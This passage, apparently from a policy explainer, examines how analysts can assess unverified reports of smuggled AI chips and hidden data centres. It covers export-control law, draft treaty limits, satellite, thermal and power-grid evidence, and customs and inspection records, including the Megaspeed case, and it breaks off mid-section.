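# Finding illegal AI compute from unverified reports when sensor coverage is poor

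## What is illegal AI compute, and what does an analyst start with?

AI compute means the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence models, and the data centres that house them. It is illegal if someone bought, moved or used the chips in breach of the law. People who do this have reason to hide it, so the first news of a hidden site may be an unverified report, which is a claim that nobody has independently checked. An unverified report whose origin is also unclear is a rumour.

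It is hard for an analyst to know what to believe when satellites and other sensors can neither confirm a rumour nor rule it out. Nobody has yet had to enforce a treaty on AI compute, so the direct evidence on how such rumours turn out comes from export-control cases. Other evidence comes from proposals for AI agreements and the long record of nuclear and weapons intelligence.

### Chips, data centres and megawatts

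A data centre is one or more buildings full of servers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. In a training run, developers feed a model large quantities of data while optimisation algorithms check the quality of its outputs and improve them. This description of training is close to the definition in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls. Once training ends, the same chips can run the finished model for customers, which engineers call inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts compute use as large-scale when it takes thousands of AI chips for multiple months.

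Real stocks mix several kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing capacity. The H100 is a data-centre chip launched in 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) bases the conversion on how many 8-bit operations a chip performs per second.

Counting chips also gives a rough idea of the electricity a site needs. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, but a working data centre needs about twice that per chip, because the rest of the server, the network and the cooling draw power too. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, at about 300 megawatts (MW) for 200,000 chips. That is 1.5 kilowatts (kW) a chip with everything included, which gives:

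- 10,000 H100e × 1.5 kW = 15 MW
- 100,000 H100e × 1.5 kW = 150 MW

These figures are too high for newer hardware. US rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip works on. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists the H100 at 15,832 TPP and Nvidia's later B200 at 36,000. About 44,000 B200s therefore equal 100,000 H100e, and they draw less power than 100,000 H100s would. An analyst who estimates a site's computing capacity from its power supply has to guess the chip generation, and the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

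### What the law forbids now

US law matters most today. Since October 2022, BIS has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Its rules apply to transactions: exports, re-exports from third countries, and transfers between users abroad. Moving chips out of a lawful supply chain to a forbidden buyer or place is called diversion. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. Chips may be brought into China in violation of US law and then resold there legally, because, according to Epoch AI, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. So a person in China who openly offers such chips for sale isn't necessarily admitting to a crime.

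The American rules changed repeatedly in 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse a licence to ship Nvidia's H200, or chips of similar or lower performance, from the United States to China, and introduced case-by-case review. Among other conditions, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the exporter ships to American customers, and a US laboratory must test the chips first. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for re-exports from third countries. Two identical H200s in the same rack in Shenzhen can therefore differ in legal status if one came from the United States under licence and a broker sent the other from Southeast Asia. The more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred from China altogether, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping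 AI chips to China*.

It is unclear whether the licensed trade will continue. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling US$2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Beijing has also restricted imports. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters account relayed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An accurate report of a warehouse full of Nvidia chips in Hong Kong could therefore describe chips that are there legally.

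Renting chips is harder to classify as legal or illegal than shipping them. A 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but BIS did not say whether that covered a Chinese firm renting time on chips someone else owned. Many firms assumed renting was allowed, and data centres were built across Southeast Asia to serve them. BIS tightened its position on purchases in guidance issued on 31 May 2026. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, interprets the guidance as requiring a licence for sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad but allowing firms to keep running chips they had already bought.

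Then, on 19 November, a new rule took effect that deals directly with renting. Under the rule, as summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for any chip that it knows will go to a foreign data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The total includes all data centres that operate as one linked system, so splitting the chips between those sites doesn't avoid the threshold. National Law Review puts the threshold at 758 H100s or 334 B200s. At 1.5 kW a chip, 758 H100s need a little over 1 MW, far below the 10 MW at which BIS had told exporters in 2025 to give a data centre additional scrutiny.

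The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-owned recipients. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to this list, with a narrower exception. The rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the government had never enforced. As written, the November rule does not cover computing time that a Chinese firm rents from a data centre inside the United States.

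BIS also claims that the 2023 rule always covered rentals in which a Chinese company took more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "significant but contestable". So for much of the compute that Chinese companies use in Southeast Asia, even someone with full access to the data centre and its customer list could not say for certain whether past use was legal. Data centres that were already selling more than half their capacity to Chinese firms have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

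The November rule also presumes that an exporter knows of a forbidden use if a data centre will not give enough information about who its customers are, unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. This is a sensible way to make sellers ask questions, but an analyst shouldn't treat it as evidence of how often secretive data centres serve Chinese firms.

### What a treaty would forbid

The second meaning of "illegal" comes from proposed agreements that no state has adopted. These would require operators to declare any cluster of chips above a set size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest numbers. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The draft agreement would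 ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The draft would also ban concentrations of more than 16 H100e, about US$500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

These limits are strict by today's standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times their ceiling.

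The chip limit and the training limit fit together, as a little arithmetic makes clear. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Suppose developers achieve 40% of that in practice. Sixteen H100s would then need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 10,000 of them would need about three days. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could finish a forbidden run and go back to ordinary work before anybody had arranged to take a photograph. (A run at the scale of the largest current models would take it far longer.)

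No such treaty is in force, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for one does not yet exist. The proposals still matter because they would change what an analyst has to look for. Under export controls, whether compute is illegal depends on the history of the chips. That history would hardly matter under the MIRI draft, which would make 10,000 legally bought chips illegal if they were in an undeclared building. The draft would also give other states a right to know about the site, which present law mostly doesn't. In the strict sense, a covert facility is a site running AI compute that its operator conceals from an authority or state entitled to know of it. A treaty would therefore turn many merely private data centres into covert ones unless their owners declared them.

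### What reaches the analyst

In an invented example, a chip broker tells a business contact that a logistics company is running "ten thousand Nvidia cards" for an AI laboratory, on an industrial estate outside a provincial city in China. The contact repeats this to a journalist, who mentions it to an official, and an analyst eventually receives it as one paragraph. From that paragraph the analyst learns the name of a company and a region, but not who the broker is or whether he saw the cards, sold them or heard about them from someone else.

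The latest sharp satellite image of the estate is fourteen months old and shows a long roof, which could cover servers or furniture. The analyst's government may have other national technical means, such as its own satellites and signals interception, which collect information remotely without the observed state's consent. But those systems have other targets, and nobody has yet pointed them at this estate. Inspectors have no right to enter the building. The analyst can still check the claim against the site's power supply. If the cards are H100s, the site needs about 15 MW, so a connection of only 1.5 MW would be strong evidence against the claim as stated.

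Five terms help in analyzing such a case. The base rate is how often claims of this kind prove true in similar cases, before considering the details of this one. The prior is the probability the analyst gives the claim before counting a new piece of evidence, such as a fresh photograph. The likelihood ratio of that photograph is how many times more probable it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A false alarm is a signal or report that points to a covert facility where there is none. The detection probability is the chance that a given search would find the facility if it were there, and an analyst needs at least a rough estimate of it to judge how strongly a photograph showing no facility counts against the claim. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, connects these quantities.

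### Three questions inside one rumour

The broker's sentence makes three claims that can be true or false separately. He says that restricted chips are present, that they form one large facility, and that an AI laboratory is using them. A worried listener will take the last claim to mean that the laboratory is training a forbidden model. The whole story can't be more probable than its least probable claim.

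Restricted chips can be present without any large facility. Epoch AI cites a vendor in China who told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Three hundred H100s need less than half a megawatt, and ten thousand chips sold in such lots would end up in dozens of places. The broker may have seen paperwork for ten thousand cards and assumed there was a building to hold them. Conversely, a very large new data centre in China may hold no restricted chips, only processors from the Chinese company Huawei. Scattered chips would still matter for a treaty. Baker and colleagues want states to be able to rule out large decentralised collections of chips as well as hidden data centres.

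What the chips are doing is the hardest of the three to establish from outside. A facility with 10,000 chips may be used only to answer customers' questions with a model trained elsewhere. "Forbidden model" also has a narrow meaning in present law. Under the 2025 BIS guidance, a licence may be necessary when a supplier knows that a model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but US rules don't limit the size of a training run. The MIRI draft would use the number of operations as the test, and satellites can't observe either that number or a model's purpose.

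Strong evidence on one question may not help answer the others. The Indian Express describes a recent study of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are published) from leading Chinese companies. The researchers found numerical patterns in the parameters that suggest the companies trained the models on Blackwell chips. If that holds up, it supports earlier claims by US officials that Chinese developers were using hardware the US bars from China. But the patterns don't show where the chips were, and the developers could have rented them in Malaysia. For the analyst with the paragraph about the industrial estate, the study makes it more believable that a Chinese laboratory would want ten thousand such cards, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the cards are in that building.

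## What can sensors show, and what do they miss?

To check whether a building holds ten thousand cards, an analyst can look at it from above, measure the heat it gives off, or find out how much electricity it uses. These methods detect the equipment that powers and cools the chips, not the chips themselves, so the analyst has to estimate the number of chips from that equipment. This works well for the very largest sites, many of which their owners announce anyway, but much less well for a site of the size the broker described.

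### Photographs from above

Ordinary satellite cameras record sunlight reflected from the ground. The detail an analyst can see depends on the resolution, which is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images every few days at ten metres, enough to notice cleared land or a new roof. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of two sites by a trained imagery analyst, recommends 50 centimetres or better for recognising a data centre's equipment. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes about 30 centimetres.

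Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, recognises AI data centres by a combination of three features, according to its *Methodology*. Cooling units, which look like rectangular boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, form a row alongside. A substation connects the site to the grid. American substations are open yards full of metalwork, but Chinese operators often put a building over theirs, so a substation on the broker's industrial estate might look like just another roof with cables coming out. A warehouse can be as large as a data centre, but it has trucks and loading bays around its edges and no comparable cooling units.

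Satellite imagery is most useful during construction. In April 2025 Khazna, a large Gulf data-centre company, announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image from earlier that month, which shows unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August, so the announcement was wrong unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures". Satellite images can therefore refute a specific claim about a known place. But an image of the same land from May 2024, before the company had announced anything, shows two fenced yards and some white storage units, with nothing to suggest that a data centre was coming.

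A finished site changes little from month to month, and cars in the car park show only that people work there. An older image, taken before the roof went on, may show how the rows of server racks will run, so an analyst with a fourteen-month-old image should also search the archive for earlier ones.

It is harder to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Epoch AI offers its three features as a way to rule out warehouses and factories, but a data centre that hosts websites and company databases also needs chillers, generators and a substation. Ordinary data centres are also common. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, though that share has almost certainly fallen since. They think the cooling equipment for AI chips might look different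 from above, but they expect that a determined government could disguise the difference. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who both study computing power, argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from satellite images. An unusual amount of cooling for a building's size is still a clue that it holds AI chips, but imagery alone is unlikely to confirm this.

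### From fans to chips

Epoch AI's map of data centres is the most developed public attempt to turn such images into numbers. Its researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, databases or social media, and then look for it in satellite images. After reading in the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, for example, they searched Madison County for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find data centres without a lead, because the buildings may be too generic. Even a rumour can therefore help, by giving analysts a place to look.

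Once the researchers have a site, they identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives the capacity of each unit. Two formulas then convert cooling into power:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

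IT power is the power that servers and network equipment use. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lighting add. Peak power usage effectiveness is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power, gives the number of chips.

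At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

Most estimates are less exact. According to manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another figure to compare with, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same figures, so this comparison favors the model. It also estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the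 true value.

Suppose an analyst estimates from the chillers on the broker's estate that the site can draw 15 MW, enough for 10,000 H100s. If the estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the site could power about 7,000 to 14,000 H100s, and a factor of two widens the range to 5,000 to 20,000.

Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause larger errors. When the researchers first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW). They could see this was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller mistake of the same kind would be easier to miss. Some buildings also have no cooling equipment outside that analysts could count. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such data centre can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

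Better images can't remove the error that comes from guessing the chip type. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses the method to estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e, assuming the chips are Huawei's Ascend models. The largest site on the map, Colossus 2 in Memphis, gets 1,475,000 H100e from 1,246 MW, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, Horinger's power would support about 200,000 H100e. If the site secretly held the newest American chips, its roof would look the same, but the estimate would be too low by a factor of about 2.5.

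Epoch AI narrows its errors by comparing independent sources. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of total power, between 139 and 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Some came from companies' direct reports of their power capacity, which an analyst studying a hidden site wouldn't have. The first Colossus site is a fairer guide to what cooling equipment alone can show. The calculations there gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

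### How much of the world the map covers

Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity operating worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. It compared the capacity it had mapped with the total that chip sales imply. Coverage has grown quickly. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported 15% in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported 44%, across 86 sites, in September 2026. Epoch AI says the database now has 99 sites, with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads.

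The 46% is a share of computing capacity, so giant sites dominate it, and it does not measure the chance that the researchers would find a covert facility. The average mapped site has a capacity of about 206 MW, almost fourteen times what the broker's building would need. Most mapped sites are in the United States, where owners file permits and issue press releases. Epoch AI expects to miss sites too obscure for any news report or database to mention, and it warns that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. The chance of finding a 15 MW site whose owner wants no attention must therefore be far below 46%. The unmapped 54% does not measure hidden compute either, since most of it is presumably in lawful data centres that the researchers have not yet mapped.

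### Heat

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a site running at 15 MW gives off about 15 MW of heat. Thermal infrared sensors measure the radiation that warm surfaces emit. They can show that equipment is running, which an ordinary photograph usually can't, and roughly how hard it is running, but they can't identify the equipment.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call infrared "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centres, because the heat from computing hardware is difficult to mask. They infer this from the amount of heat, not from a trial in which someone found a data centre this way. Baker and colleagues are less hopeful. They list satellite images, including infrared ones, only as a supplement to stronger methods, in a group of methods they consider either very limited in scope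 or clearly possible to circumvent. The Federation of American Scientists treats thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research.

The equipment for such research is recent. The British company SatVu launched its HotSat-2 satellite on 30 March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. Each pixel covers about 12 square metres, so a long bank of chillers should stand out, but a single unit would blur into its surroundings. Sunlight is another difficulty because it delivers about 1 kW per square metre at midday, so a warehouse roof of 15,000 square metres receives as much heat as ten thousand H100s give off. Images taken at night avoid this problem.

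Many innocent sites also give off a lot of heat, including steelworks, glassworks and ordinary data centres. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* describes a thermal image that SatVu released from its previous satellite, showing a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas. An analyst could easily have mistaken the mine for an AI facility, because it is full of computers working hard.

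### Electricity

An analyst may learn a site's power use from the utility's publications, the grid operator's data or the size of the substation. In Memphis, the local utility published a satellite image of the Colossus site with the substations marked, one at 8 MW and a planned one at 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists estimated from the size of a third substation that it could supply about another 150 MW, which matched the utility's announcement. But grid data alone would have missed some of the site's power. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines there, although the proposed permits covered only 15.

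In a less open country, Wasil and colleagues suggest, a government might obtain grid data through espionage. They think total energy use could be converted into an approximate number of operations, but the result may be precise enough to detect only large violations. The analyst also has to distinguish use from capacity, because Epoch AI finds that data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average. A 15 MW site would therefore appear in the records as 9 to 12 MW, which is as much as many factories and cold stores use.

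Power use becomes a weaker clue every year because chips do more computation per watt. Scher and Thiergart estimate the improvement at about 1.6 times a year. If that continues for three years, a new cluster with the computing capacity of the broker's ten thousand H100s will need less than 4 MW.

The legal limits are already far below what sensors can reliably detect. The threshold in the new American rule on remote access corresponds to little more than 1 MW. The 16 H100e in MIRI's draft treaty need about 24 kW, roughly the power of ten electric kettles, so satellites can't be used to enforce that limit.

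### Underground construction

Cameras can record much less of an underground site, but the digging can be visible. At Ajman, the planned area was about 1,000 square metres per megawatt. At that ratio, building a 15 MW hall five metres high would mean removing 75,000 cubic metres of rock and soil, or several thousand lorry loads. The true figure could be much lower, because an underground builder would pack the equipment more tightly.

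Wasil and colleagues mention that the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial satellite images to reveal new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. But its analysts already knew where to look. Radar satellites can also detect whether the ground has sunk, sometimes by only a few millimetres, by comparing echoes from successive passes. Seismic instruments can record blasting and heavy drilling if they are close enough.

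All these methods measure digging. At best they give an upper limit on floor space, and so a very loose upper limit on computing capacity. Mines, metro lines, road tunnels and ordinary bunkers produce the same signals. There is very little published evidence on how well these methods would find a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar among the sensors that still need assessment, and Baker and colleagues expect that inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden site from satellite images and public information. They add that building underground would probably involve more people, any of whom might reveal the site.

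### Training spread over several sites

The broker's ten thousand cards, which we have so far assumed are in one building, could be split across several sites. In one common form of distributed training, each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. The sites then exchange gradients, which are numbers used to adjust the model's parameters, and all apply the same adjustment. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model this way across multiple data centres, over its own fast network. Newer methods let the sites exchange gradients less often, so slower connections are enough.

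Scher and Thiergart describe how a training run that needs 100,000 H100s could be split across twenty sites of 5,000 each. They estimate that each site would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal a secret data centre. They suggest that a state could afford this even if it cost an illustrative 30% more than using a single site. They say it is unclear how far distributed training will succeed, but they think even modest progress would cause serious problems for anybody trying to verify an agreement. This is one of their main reasons for tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for buildings.

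Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calls the massive chillers of large data centres hard to hide, which seems to contradict Scher and Thiergart, but the two sources are mostly discussing sites of different sizes. Epoch AI has in mind places like Abilene, where a single building needs about 147 MW, while Scher and Thiergart are worried about 6 MW sites. Whether infrared or power data could pick out the small sites is still disputed, and only trials can settle that. Twenty small sites would give an observer twenty chances to notice one, but each would look like an ordinary small data centre, so finding one would prove much less than finding a large site.

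### What poor coverage means

Sensor coverage is poor, for a claim about a site of a given size in a given place and period, if the available sensors would probably fail to distinguish that site from innocent ones. By this definition the same satellites can give good coverage of a 300 MW campus in Texas and poor coverage of 15 MW in a provincial Chinese city. Six conditions cause it:

- Infrequent imaging. Companies now take the largest data centres from empty land to operation in under two years, as Epoch AI notes. A gap of fourteen months can cover most of that work, and fitting out an existing building should take less time.
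- Cloud. Satellites pass over often enough, but in rainy regions many of the images show only cloud.
- Small or shared buildings. The Federation of American Scientists confines its guidance to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy part of an office block or factory and lack the usual signs.
- Underground space, especially if the digging took place before anybody was taking regular pictures.
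- Missing grid data, which leaves the analyst unable to check the claim against the site's power supply.
- Training spread over several sites, which leaves no single large building to find.

At least three of these problems apply to the broker's estate. The last sharp image is old, the site is small by the standards of the published methods, and the analyst has no figures from the grid.

### How much a weak signal is worth

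Suppose a satellite now takes a sharp picture of the estate that shows a new row of chillers with enough capacity for about 15 MW. The analyst judges that such a picture would be 60% likely if the broker's facility exists, allowing for designs with no visible cooling, and 20% likely if it doesn't, because the building could be a cold store or an ordinary data centre. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. If the analyst had considered the broker's claim 10% likely before seeing the picture, the probability would rise to 25%.

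Both percentages are judgements, and it is easy to underestimate the second, which is the chance of finding chillers when there is no hidden facility. If the estate has several food-processing plants, that chance might be 40%, which would lower the ratio to 1.5.

The ratio of 3 also applies only to the claim that a large computing facility exists, not that its chips are restricted, because 15 MW of Huawei chips would need similar chillers.

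## What can documents, money and people reveal when sensors cannot?

Paperwork can sometimes identify the chips in a building when a satellite image can't. Before ten thousand Nvidia cards can run there, someone has to order them, fly them in, declare them to customs, invoice them and, quite often, borrow money against them. Many of the resulting records include the chip model.

A record's reliability depends largely on the motives of whoever filled it in. A lender wants to know exactly what it can seize if the borrower stops paying, so a loan contract may list serial numbers. A smuggler filling in a customs form has a strong motive to describe the goods vaguely.

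### Plans and purchases

Investment approvals, tenders and company filings can reveal plans to install chips before anyone has bought them. In July 2025 Bloomberg published a study of such records from Xinjiang and Qinghai, two thinly populated regions of western China. According to RCR Wireless News' summary, *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), local governments there had approved 39 data-centre projects in the last quarter of 2024, and the companies behind them hoped to install about 115,000 H100s and H200s, which US rules barred from China at the time. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* adds that about 80,500 of the chips would go to a single state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. The energy company Nyocor planned to install about 5,000 H100s in phases, starting with 2,000.

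The companies named restricted chips in filings with their own authorities when they could have named weaker chips that were easier to get, which is good evidence of what they wanted. But a company can name a chip in a permit application without having a supplier, and Xinjiang's 20% electricity discount for investors may have encouraged some of them to promise large projects. By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing services.

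Bloomberg also spoke to people who knew about US smuggling investigations or the Chinese black market. They had not heard of plans on this scale and doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000 such chips. US officials put the number of restricted Nvidia chips in China at about 25,000. That figure now looks far too low to justify dismissing the plans, because Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025 is more than 25 times as large, although it covers a later date and counts H100 equivalents rather than chips.

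The Yiwu County site would need about 120 MW, so satellite images could show whether anybody builds it, but not which chips it holds. Xinjiang's government has claimed 24,000 petaflops of processing power at one finished data centre. About 12,000 H100s would provide that much, but so could a larger number of Huawei chips.

Purchase records are stronger evidence than permits because they show that a buyer has committed money. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had procured at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth US$1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers obtained them through companies without credentials, as small parts of multimillion-dollar contracts, so a search of contract titles alone could easily have missed them.

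C4ADS says that most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Government ties are normal for a Chinese public university, so the defence ties matter more. Neither kind of tie shows what the chips were for, and 56 chips spread over several institutions are far too few for a large training run.

### Customs records and invoices

C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about US$13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, or roughly the price of one eight-chip server. If every shipment was one such server, the total would be only 400 chips.

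C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume of diverted chips. Its government records cover only about six months, and it counted chips only when a document or trade record named them explicitly. It also argues that finding any such cases in public records points to a larger problem. This is probably right, but an analyst can't infer from it how much larger the problem is. A few hundred chips could appear in the records whether smugglers moved a few thousand or several hundred thousand.

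Smugglers can avoid this sort of count by mislabelling the goods. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes a likely example. In May 2025, Shanghai Kezhan received a shipment worth US$11 million by air from Malaysia. The customs record described the goods as "storage chassis", the metal housings for storage equipment. But the product code was for computing servers, and the price was $264,108 a unit, far too much for a chassis and about right for a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200). At that price, the shipment would have contained about 42 servers. The price and code make the description hard to believe, but they don't show which chips were inside.

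Customs data can also make the trade look larger than it is. A server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to Hong Kong may appear in the import statistics of both Malaysia and Hong Kong, so an analyst who adds the totals would count it twice.

Invoices have a similar weakness. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports that, according to Chinese tax records, Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, sold 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for about US$92 million. The invoices do not specify the exact chips, but all the possible options were subject to US export controls. A company has a tax reason to make such an invoice accurate. However, the sale was within one corporate group, so the servers may have changed owner without moving, and the invoices do not identify the original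 seller. MEXC reports that Sharetronic told Bloomberg its equipment came from "legal and compliant channels", which could be true under Chinese law but not under US law.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

The best-documented attempt to compare chips imported with chips found concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing time on Nvidia hardware. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore unit of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. Bloomberg names Alice Huang as Megaspeed's founder.

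The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring picked up signs of possible diversion. According to a joint statement with the Justice Department, described in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June they inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments published this chronology only in November 2026, so outsiders long had to work mainly from trade data.

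According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia showed Megaspeed had imported at least US$4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips since its founding. The imports came to around 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells.

Bloomberg compared the imports with what Nvidia's staff found when they visited Megaspeed's data centres. The staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of inventory details that US officials received. Most of the imported Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier. Epoch AI describes the reported shortfall as tens of thousands of chips in Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres.

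An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. But the official wouldn't say whether the number of chips in the warehouses matched the number missing from the data centres. In mid-November Nvidia had said its visits showed that the chips "are where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again.

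So many chips could be missing from data centres for innocent reasons. A company may receive hardware before its buildings have power, or it may lawfully sell some of the chips to another operator. But at Megaspeed's average import price of about US$34,000, storing 60,000 idle chips would tie up about US$2 billion while newer models made them less valuable. The gap is therefore substantial evidence that something unusual happened, but it doesn't show where the chips went. A complete list of the warehouse stock, with serial numbers, could have settled much of the question.

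Even a complete inventory would show only what was on site on the day of the visit. *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that unnamed sources told The Information that DeepSeek had used chips smugglers removed from foreign data centres after they passed inspection. An inspector can guard against this by recording serial numbers and returning unannounced.

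Who does the inspecting also matters. Nvidia knows its products better than any customs officer, but it earns money from the customers it inspects. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), told Bloomberg in November 2025 that the company had found "no diversion" to China. When senators asked him under oath a year later, he answered more narrowly that, based on its investigations at the time, Nvidia did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he didn't give a yes or no answer about whether his earlier statements on Megaspeed were true. An analyst who hears that an inspection "found no diversion" needs to know how many chips the inspectors expected to find and how many they counted.

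### Raids, contracts and the blacklist

Early in 2026, Indonesian police searched the Jakarta office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found server racks, apparently still packed, but no Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The newspaper's account came from one anonymous senior Indonesian official, who also said investigators believed that much of Megaspeed's hardware had gone through Indonesia to China, possibly by private jet.

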